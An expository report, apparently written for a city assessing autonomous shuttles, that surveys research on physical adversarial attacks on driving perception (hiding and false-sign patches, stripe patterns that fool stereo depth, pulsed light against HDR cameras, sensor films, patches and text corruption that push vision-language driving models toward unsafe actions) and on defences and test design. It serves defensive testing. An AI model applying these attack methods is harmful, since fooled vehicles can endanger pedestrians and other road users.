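The appropriate test conditions depend on the medium of the attack. Gupta and Passerone mention reflective patches that become active only in a car's headlights at night, so a vulnerable detector would pass a daytime test.

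Testing then usually moves through three stages, from cheap to realistic:

| Stage | What it can miss | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Digital: insert the pattern into stored images or simulated scenes | Printed colours, glare, the camera's own processing | Model version, limit on the change, number of searches, results on unaltered images |
| Printed: photograph the real pattern indoors with the vehicle's camera | Sunlight, long distances, motion, busy backgrounds | Camera settings, distance, angle, light level, differences between prints |
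| Outdoor: film or drive past the pattern | Other sites, seasons and cameras; whether the vehicle would brake | Speed, weather, light level, distance and angle, and every pass, including those where the attack failed |

An attack can succeed more often outdoors than in digital trials. In Ma and colleagues' tests, DiffSign's false stop sign fooled the DETR detector in 42% of digital trials but in 99% of outdoor frames. For another detector, YOLO v4, the rate fell from 78.6% in digital trials to 64% outdoors. The conditions differed, since the outdoor test took place on a sunny day with the camera facing the sign, while the digital trials used random sizes and backgrounds. Even so, testers should try some of the weaker digital patterns outdoors.

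### False signs from an image generator

DiffSign is an appearing attack. It uses a text-to-image model to produce posters that look like street art or advertising but that detectors classify as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

Ma and colleagues filmed the posters outdoors at distances from 30 metres down to close range, at several angles and in three lighting conditions. The attack succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. A false 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames in each lighting condition. A false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, so the overall figure would mislead anyone assessing a service that runs at night.

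Distance mattered as much. On YOLO v4, the false stop sign succeeded in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% between 25 and 30 metres. On Faster R-CNN, the false speed limit's success rate instead rose with distance at close range, from 53% within 5 metres to 100% between 5 and 10 metres.

An appearing attack has to fool the detector but not people, because an image that fools both is a counterfeit sign. Ma and colleagues therefore asked 121 people whether each image contained a real sign. The share who said yes was 90% for genuine signs, 21% for DiffSign, and 68% for an older attack that left the word "STOP" in the picture. This makes the older attack's success against detectors much less surprising.

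The posters were also tested on two production cars. Each car drove past ten times per set-up while a passenger watched the displays, and the false sign appeared on 97% of passes. Closed-loop tests are needed to find out whether a false sign on the dashboard leads the car to brake.

### Stripes that shift depth

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from its left and right lenses. If the point's position differs by d pixels, its distance is

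Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. Take an invented camera for which fB is 120. A point that shifts by 12 pixels is 10 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image, matches at 8 and 16 pixels look just as good as the true one, and they give distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this ambiguity with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving set-up, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack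 was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the effect can also occur naturally, for example with regularly spaced fence posts. An assurer can therefore ask for tests on striped surfaces as part of ordinary safety work, even if nobody expects an attack.

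Repeating a texture does not always fool a model. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a patch with a repeated texture, placed 7 metres away, whose distance the model estimated at 7.1 metres. A different layout made the patch much more effective, so a tester who had tried only the first patch would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. These findings are compatible with the Florida results, because the patterns, their size and the models all differed.

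Texture can also hide objects from stereo cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with a pattern that blended it into the background in the depth estimate, and a full perception system then missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

### Light and film at the sensor

Many cameras use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which merges short and long exposures taken in quick succession into one image that shows both bright and dark areas. HDR relies on the lighting staying steady between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. The merged image can then be too dark, too bright or low in contrast before it reaches any detector.

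The controls are the best part of the design. The team tested seven cameras in the dark under four conditions: no added light, steady light of matched brightness, light flashing at random frequencies, and the attack. On a Wyze security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 with steady light and 81.5 with random flashing. Under the attack it was 9.0, darker than with no added light. The camera switched to its low-visibility mode in all ten attack trials and in none of the 20 trials with steady or randomly flashing light.

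The choice of control changed some results considerably. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50% of frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, but only 24.9% were that much darker than under random flashing. Three cameras showed no severe darkening of the whole frame in either comparison. In a camera with HDR switched off, 27% to 30% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, so HDR does not cause all of the disturbance.

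An eighth device ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front of it. Without the attack, OpenPilot showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under attack, it showed no path. The part of the image containing a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23 of 100 frames, but a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. The trial did not test a steady light for comparison, so ordinary dazzle could explain the missing path. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below about 8% in daylight. The evidence so far points to a possible problem for a moving shuttle at night and at close range.

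Attackers who can touch the vehicle can also tamper with its sensors. At the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented perspective-shift attacks on lidar and cameras. The attacker places a particular tape over the sensor (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) warns that even an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents.

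A test of this attack should measure how far objects appear to move, as well as whether the detector still finds them. If a film shifted the apparent direction of everything by one degree, a cyclist 30 metres ahead would appear about half a metre to one side. The shuttle could then steer wrongly even if the detector labelled the cyclist correctly in every frame. Testers should also cover both sensors at once, because a design that uses lidar to check the camera may fail if both are wrong in the same direction.

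None of this shows that such attacks are happening on the road. André Weimerskirch wrote in his keynote abstract for the same conference (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026) that confirmed security incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning. He expects AI to make attacks cheaper and open them to more people.

### Vision-language driving models

Fernandez and colleagues tested transfer between three driving models that combine vision with language: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a simulated street, they put a pattern on a bus-shelter advertisement near a crossing, designed to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. The success rates were:

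| Pattern designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Every pattern worked more than half the time on models it was not designed for. A second scenario, with a billboard beside a motorway, gave slightly higher figures throughout.

The explanation for the transfer is less certain. Fernandez and colleagues report stronger transfer between Dolphins and LeapVAD and attribute it to similar image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers. But the highest transfer in the table is from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, which they classify as having a different kind of encoder. They base their conclusion on ratios of success rates, and the published ratio for that pair is 0.85, although their own definition gives 1.01. The raw success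 rates are therefore safer to use.

The test was also small, with five runs per combination and 8 to 12 frames sampled per run. Fernandez and colleagues ran the scenarios without a pattern to see how often the models gave unsafe advice anyway. An ordinary advertisement in the same place would have been a better control, because it would have shown whether any bright poster distracts the models.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues digitally altered driving videos, using a separate video model as the surrogate. On one dataset, the attack succeeded on 71% of videos for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% for Dolphins, the only one of the three built for driving. They counted an attack as successful when the model's descriptions before and after it shared few words. But "slow down" and "reduce speed", which they give as instructions with the same meaning, share no words. Some of the successes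 may be harmless rewording, so the figures can't be compared with those for unsafe recommendations.

### Signs of a bad test

A missing benign control is the easiest fault to spot. If a detector misses 10% of signs with adversarial stickers at night, the attack may look modestly successful, but the same detector may miss 8% of clean signs in the same conditions. The city's testers need clean signs and also signs with ordinary stickers of the same size. Without the ordinary stickers, they can't separate the effect of the attacker's search from the effect of covering part of the sign.

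Results from a single distance are another warning sign, especially if it is a distance at which the camera works well and not the one at which the vehicle has to act. For the shuttles, an assurer should look first at results from distances greater than 21 metres plus an allowance for the software's reaction time.

A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. The testers may have reused an old published pattern, run the search once, or optimised for a single view. Testers can check for this by raising, in steps, the share of the sign that the attack may cover. An attack allowed to cover half the sign should do at least as well as one allowed a quarter, and an attack allowed to cover all of it should hide the sign almost every time. If success doesn't rise in this way, the search is faulty and its failures are not evidence that the detector is robust.

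An attack's success rate per frame can overstate or understate its success rate per pass. Suppose the camera sees a sign in 40 frames before the braking point, the software registers a sign after a single detection, and the frames are independent. A hiding attack that succeeds in 90% of frames then hides the sign for the whole approach on only about 1.5% of passes (0.9^40). An appearing attack that succeeds in 10% of frames produces at least one false detection on about 98.5% of passes.

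Neither percentage would hold on the road, because real frames are not independent and many systems require several detections or remember a sign once they have registered it. Testers therefore have to run whole passes through the complete recognition software and count the passes in which it registers the sign in time.

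## Finding out whether a fooled model makes the vehicle fail

A shuttle whose detector misses an altered stop sign may still stop at the line, because several other components lie between the detector and the brakes. Each of them can correct the error, pass it on or prolong it.

A tracker links detections from frame to frame and typically keeps an object for up to 3 seconds after the detector loses it. Some vehicles also store a sign until they pass it. Sensor fusion can reveal a solid object that the camera missed, although lidar reveals little of what is printed on a sign. A map may record a stop line at the junction, and the planner may slow down for crossing traffic anyway. The same components can also do harm, since a tracker that keeps a real sign through a few bad frames will keep a false one too.

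Many vehicles also have a safety controller, such as automatic emergency braking, which acts when a collision is close. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines how widely used controllers respond when misleading objects cause perception errors. It identifies recurring failures that led to unsafe outcomes, though simple safeguards inside the controller reduced them. An assurer should therefore not count the controller as protection until someone has tested it with wrong inputs.

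Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much the components after the detector matter when an attack hides a stop sign. They printed signs from three published attacks of this kind, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and noted how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks hid the sign from the detectors up to 71% of the time, but in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, no attack made the car cross the stop line.

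The car had always begun tracking the sign before it had to brake. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, SIB, the YOLO v3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. It averages all nine bands, and YOLO v2, the detector behind the figure, never found even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, it missed the clean sign about 66% of the time, so the attack accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

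A better attack, which Wang, Luo and colleagues designed around the sign's apparent size during an approach and the car's braking distance, raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. Attacks on steering may also have to get past fewer components. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems steer cars out of their lane before a driver could react.

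### Three attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested commercially available cars rather than simulated ones in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands, which they call C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five car-sign pairs.

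On each pair, the team tried three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, developing each one separately on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They ran each of the 30 combinations (5 pairs × 3 attacks × 2 models) three times. None of the attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them and first tested them on the models used to develop them. They succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor reimplementation is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

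The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the clean signs on every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on the four cars |
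|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 runs |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 6 of 90 runs (6.67%) |

Two combinations succeeded on all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes were against C2's recognition of stop signs, using RP2 developed on Faster R-CNN and SIB developed on YOLO v5. C2 displayed the speed limit correctly under every attack. The published success rates did not predict these results, since the attack with the highest rate failed in every test and the attack with the lowest rate was one of the two that succeeded.

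An assurer should read the results for each combination of car and pattern, because the 6.67% does not describe the risk to any particular car. Two printed patterns worked on the C2 every time, while nothing in the test fooled the other three cars. An attacker who knows this would choose the car and the pattern accordingly.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every sale by five brands, but the team tested only one car model from four of those brands, so it is closer to an upper limit than a lower one.

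### Spatial memorisation

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team tested the cars' memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for 1 or 3 seconds, then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory in every trial, and C1 in none. The team calls this spatial memorisation because the car discards the sign when it passes a place, not after a set time.

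With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose an attack always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it would fail on every pass if it were a hiding attack and succeed on every pass if it were an appearing attack.

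The team turned this into two system-level success rates, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n), where m = d/(vt)

Here d is the distance over which the software can detect the clean sign, v is the vehicle's speed and t is the time needed to memorise a sign, so m is the number of separate chances to memorise it. Testers measure the per-frame success rate fᵢ in each of n distance bands, and the exponent divides the m chances among the bands.

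For example, one of the city's shuttles travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. If it can detect a sign over 30 metres and needs 0.27 seconds to memorise it, it covers 3 metres per chance and gets ten chances. An attack that succeeds half the time at each of them has these rates:

Hiding: 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Appearing: 1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the results of white-box hiding attacks in this way. RP2 fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% at the system level, FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's appearing version had only about a third of the hiding version's per-frame rate but a higher system-level rate, at 87.6%.

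These figures depend heavily on t, the time a car takes to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. One second was always long enough for the three cars with memory, but the team did not test shorter times and instead averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For SIB at 30 mph, that average is the published hiding rate of 45.1%, but the team's formula gives about 70% if t is 1 second and about 0.1% if t is 0.05 seconds.

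Multiplying the rates also assumes the ten chances are independent, which is doubtful for a fixed patch. The print, the light and the detector stay the same throughout a pass, and the view changes only gradually, so a patch that works at one moment will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, a patch that works half the time either works for a whole pass or not at all. Hiding and appearing would then each succeed on 50% of passes, instead of 0.1% and 99.9% respectively. A real patch probably falls somewhere between these extremes.

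Spatial memorisation doesn't fully explain the cars' resistance either. C1 lacks it and still resisted all six combinations, while C2 has it and was the only car fooled. The commercial detectors must also differ from the academic ones in ways that make them harder to fool, but the team could only guess at those differences from outside the cars.

### What three runs prove

If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate may still be high. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, p:

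(1 − p)^3 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

The shortcut 3/n gives 100% here because it works only when p is small. Each of the 28 combinations that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%. By the same calculation, the two that always worked could have a true rate as low as 37%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because all three runs of each combination gave the same result. But an attack that works 30% of the time has about a 34% chance (0.7^3) of failing three times in a row. They also point out that a single run contains many detection moments, but these add evidence only to the extent that they are independent.

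Daylight limited the number of runs. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a much longer session. If all 42 passes had used a single sign and none had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would have fallen to about 7%, but only for that sign in that light. A sensible plan is to try many combinations a few times each, then retest on different days the ones that worked and those that would do the most harm.

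The low speed also made the rooftop test harder for the attacks than an ordinary street would be, which limits what their failures show. At 5 mph a car gets six times as many chances to memorise a sign as at 30 mph. Suppose it gets five chances at 30 mph and thirty at 5 mph, and a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding each time. The attack would then hide the sign on 59% of passes at 30 mph (0.9^5) but only 4% at 5 mph (0.9^30).

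The test also could not show whether a map would help, because no map contains a temporary sign on a car park roof. The city's shuttles have a map of their routes, which should protect them when a permanent sign is hidden. But the map may not show a stop sign that a road crew put up that morning.

### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving models turn camera images and text directly into a path. They need closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. If a model wrongly steers left, a recorded video still shows the view from the middle of the lane, while a closed-loop test shows the view from further left, so the error can shrink or grow. *AD²* (2026) points out that such errors can cascade, and that few researchers have attacked end-to-end driving systems in closed-loop tests.

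In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which produce a path and write out their reasoning. They corrupted only the text input, not the camera images, by changing capitals, scrambling words and altering characters. A noisy microphone or poor speech recognition could have a similar effect without an attacker.

In 50 simulated clips, the corrupted text altered the trajectory in 72% of runs for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. A run counted if the car's distance from the reference path exceeded the distance in the clean run by more than 0.5 metres for at least four steps in a row. The threshold matters a great deal:

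| Extra path error | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| More than 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| More than 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| More than 3 m | 32% | 20% |

A half-metre shift in a car's path may put it over a lane marking or make no difference. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only about three or four collisions across the 50 clips, so most of the altered paths did not end in a crash. But the team corrupted the text at random in these runs and did not search for the most damaging version, so a determined attacker might cause more collisions.

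The clean runs were an unsteady baseline because Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with correct text, and it left the road less often in some corrupted runs. Subtracting the clean run's error also does not remove chance differences between simulated runs. A tester can measure these differences by running every clip twice with clean text and reporting how often the second run would count as a successful attack.

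The stated reasoning was only weakly linked to the path driven. The content of Alpamayo 1's reasoning changed in 48% to 62% of runs, depending on which part the team scored, but a large change in either the reasoning or the path often came with little change in the other. In six clips in which Alpamayo 1 left the road, its reasoning had changed considerably, but its path error just beforehand was on average only 0.03 metres more than in the clean run. An assurer should therefore not accept a sensible written explanation as evidence of a safe path.

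In separate tests without closed-loop driving, malicious instructions in clean, readable text had little effect on either model. Testing only such text would have missed the weakness. A simple filter that repairs the text made the attacks much less successful.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, the same three models as in their transfer tests. They again put patches on a bus shelter and a motorway billboard in the CARLA driving simulator, and designed the billboard patch to make the models steer towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch.

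These percentages count bad recommendations per frame, not collisions. They are still worrying because the bad recommendations lasted an average of six to eight frames in a row, so a planner that waits for three to five frames to agree would have accepted them. The long runs are also some evidence that the frames did not fail independently. If each frame had failed independently 75% of the time, the longest run of failures in ten frames would average about five.

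The timing in this comparison needs checking. The team sampled a frame every half second. The billboard patch is visible from 80 metres away, a distance that a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That allows about seven frames per run, but the team reports 8 to 12, so it is unclear how many seconds the failures lasted.

LeapVAD's results may show another gap between a model's description of a scene and its recommended action. With the bus-shelter patch in view, its descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, and its recommended action was to accelerate in 68.4%. These total 116.6%, so both must have occurred in at least 16.6% of frames. But Fernandez and colleagues counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a description of an empty crossing would also count.

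### Which outcomes to measure

An attack can have a high success rate without making a collision more likely. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against one driving planner on one recorded drive, yet it did not change the collision rate of any of the four planners tested. A patch designed to cause collisions also had a 100% success rate, but it doubled the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%.

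Overall driving scores can mislead as well. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked a driving model called SimLingo on ten simulated routes by digitally altering one camera frame in every ten. Such an attacker needs access to the vehicle's image stream, so the results say little about stickers, but the range of outcomes is instructive. Four of the six attacks they compared gave these averages:

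| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

NCF is the most destructive attack when judged by route completion, but the car never set off. FGSM let the car travel furthest and caused the most collisions. Zeng and colleagues regard freezing as the less severe failure, which is fair for one car at the start of a route. But a shuttle that freezes in a live lane can cause a crash behind it, and a pattern that froze all 50 shuttles would shut down the service.

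Collisions are rare, so testers also need a measure of near misses. The usual one is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the vehicle's closing speed. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) applies it to vehicles that share sensor data, where false data can make a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane. In 4 of 10 closed-loop runs, the attacked vehicle braked late, and its time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

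The danger threshold should be based on how hard the vehicle can brake. A shuttle that travels at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and brakes at 3 m/s² needs a time to collision of at least 11.1 / (2 × 3) ≈ 1.9 seconds, plus the software's reaction time, to stop before a stationary obstacle. A time to collision of 2.6 seconds would leave a small margin, and 1.5 seconds would mean a collision unless the shuttle braked harder or steered away.

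Tests of appearing attacks should count needless stops. Ma and colleagues put false stop signs in front of a simulated car, with ten runs for each attack. Their own DiffSign posters made the car stop every time, while three older attacks, including SIB, never did. The detector recognised DiffSign from as far as 30 metres, but recognised SIB's false sign only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. A false sign that appears on a car's dashboard may therefore still be detected too late to make the car brake. SysAA counts a detection at any distance as a success, so it gave SIB's false sign 87.6% even though the sign never stopped the simulated car.

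For the city's shuttles, testers could record the following on every pass, with and without the attack:

| Outcome | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Whether it happened, what the shuttle hit and at what speed | Treating a few runs without a crash as proof of safety |
| Stop-line violation | How far past the line the shuttle went, and its speed there | Counting frames in which the detector missed the sign |
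| Lane or road departure | The greatest distance outside the lane, and for how long | Treating every change of path as a departure |
| Time to collision | The lowest value during the pass | Using a threshold that ignores the shuttle's braking |
| Needless stop | How hard the shuttle braked and how long it stayed still | Leaving it out because nobody crashed |

### How far to trust a simulator

Nobody can run most of these tests with real pedestrians, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones and describes two dangers. If the simulated conditions are easier than real ones, the tests miss failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence. Unrealistic faults in the simulator create false alarms, and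 engineers waste time on failures that could not happen.

Experiments cited in the review show that both dangers are real. In some, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. In others, only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on the physical vehicle. Some simulators also give different results when a tester repeats the same run. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one kind of measure, such as the realism of the images together with the vehicle's behaviour. A simulator can therefore have published evidence that its images are realistic but none that its test verdicts are right.

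The realism a simulator needs depends on what it is used to test. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), engineers from several companies said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because reflections, materials and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. An experiment in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) supports this view. It compared tests in software, with a real vehicle in a virtual world, in mixed reality and in the real world, and found that differences in perception changed driving behaviour more than differences in steering and braking did.

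Simulators are less reliable for testing evasion attacks because these attacks work through perception, the part that simulators reproduce least well. A digital attack can also be much stronger than anything an attacker could print. In *Off the Rails*, changes tailored to every frame produced collisions in 38.4% of cases, compared with 13.6% for a single fixed patch.

A better approach is to take the perception results from real recordings and simulate only the rest, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did with their printed stop signs. However, if a detector missed the sign in 60% of real frames at some distance, their simulator dropped 60% of the detections there at random. This again assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, which makes it very unlikely that the simulated sign stays hidden for a whole approach. Testers can avoid the problem by replaying the detections from each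 real pass in their original order.

The simulator's results then need checking on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian and a full-size shuttle, since Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that results from scaled-down vehicles may not carry over. Testing only signs that fooled the simulated shuttle can reveal the simulator's false alarms, but testers should also include signs that the simulated shuttle handled correctly, to find failures the simulator missed. They need more than a handful of these, because even if ten cause no failures on the track, up to 26% of the signs that passed in simulation could still fool the real shuttle.

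## Hardening perception and checking that the defence holds

If the city's tests find a stop sign that makes a shuttle cross the stop line, its engineers can retrain the detector, add a defence with a mathematical guarantee, check the camera against other information, clean up the input, or make the shuttle slow down or stop when something looks wrong. Each option reduces accuracy or availability or adds computing time, and each can fail in known ways.

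### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers show the model attacked images together with the correct answers. The training objective has two parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the same search a tester runs to find an evasion input, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the search takes ten steps per image, training needs about eleven times as much computation, but the finished model runs as fast as before. Developers can protect accuracy on clean images by including them in training, and they made up half the training data in *IPG* (2025).

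In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how training on stop signs with patches affects a YOLO detector. The training cut the success rate of SysAdv, an attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues designed around a car's approach to the sign, from 72.8% to 19.0%. It also slightly reduced the detector's ordinary accuracy, measured by mAP50, from 0.562 to 0.539. A perfect mAP50 is 1, and missed objects and false detections lower it.

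The protection hardly extended to people. Rectangular patches still hid them in 67.6% of images, down from 68.5%, and square patches worked better than before. For cars, attack success fell from 91.3% to 61.4% with one type of patch. The city would therefore have to train on every class of object that matters, and it still wouldn't know how the detector would perform against a new kind of attack.

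### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer for a particular image. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, provides such proofs for any image classifier. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser originally certified 62.1% of images in the general-purpose ImageNet collection against a patch covering 2% of the image.

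Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs. Their attacker may place one square patch, covering 2.4% of the image, anywhere. The defence has 36 square masks, arranged so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. It works as follows:

1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer.
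2. Otherwise, it takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, it accepts that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes, it accepts the majority answer.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. No patch can then succeed, because one mask always hides it. The copy with that mask gets the correct label wherever the second mask is placed, so the correct label passes the second step. A wrong label fails that step because one of the added masks hides the patch, and the classifier then gives the correct label.

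With a normally trained network, the defence certified 4.8% of signs. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on masked images, with extra masks near the centre, and raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network with no defence.

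The guarantee is much narrower than the city's claim. If a sign fills half the image, a patch covering 2.4% of the image covers about 5% of the sign, but the attacker in the city's claim may cover a quarter of the sign with several stickers. Larger patches are harder to certify against. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the share of images that one method could certify fell almost linearly as the patch grew. *CertMask* (2025), like earlier work, tests patches covering 1% to 3% of the image on ImageNet.

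The certificate also requires a clean image and its correct label. A shuttle on the road has neither, so it cannot determine whether the sign ahead is among the 60%. *MRCert* (2026) tries to address this by certifying images that already contain a patch.

A classifier can read a sign only after a detector has found it. ObjectSeeker applies masking to detectors, but Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector. On their vehicle computer, that slowdown would cut the rate from 66.9 frames per second to about 0.7, so a shuttle at 40 km/h would travel 16 metres between frames.

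Certified detection is a weaker guarantee but easier to obtain. It means that a patch of the stated size cannot change the model's answer without raising an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), whose tests include traffic signs, presents a method that could certify almost every image it classified correctly. The shuttle then needs a safe response to the alarm.

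### Checks across sensors, time and maps

For a fixed stop sign, the map is probably the cheapest defence. If the shuttle brakes for every stop line on its map, hiding the sign achieves nothing. But the shuttle must also obey real signs that are not yet on the map, so the map does not protect it against appearing attacks.

Comparing successive frames can reveal objects that vanish without a natural explanation. A real sign leaves the picture gradually as the vehicle passes it, while a patch can make it disappear from one frame to the next. Wu and colleagues built this check into their defence, AdROD, which generates up to ten randomly varied detectors for each frame. Each detector is trained to read images scrambled in a different way, so a patch that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. AdROD-I runs all of them on every frame. AdROD-II runs the normal detector and adds the others only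 after a tracked object has been missing for three frames.

In an outdoor test with a printed SysAdv patch, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. However, the recording started 20 metres from the sign, and the patch began to affect the undefended detector only at 12 metres. A shuttle at 40 km/h needs 21 metres to stop, so the test provides little evidence about the distances that matter most to the city. In a separate vehicle security challenge, with another camera and a car at 20 km/h, two versions of the patch succeeded in 22% to 35% of frames despite the defence.

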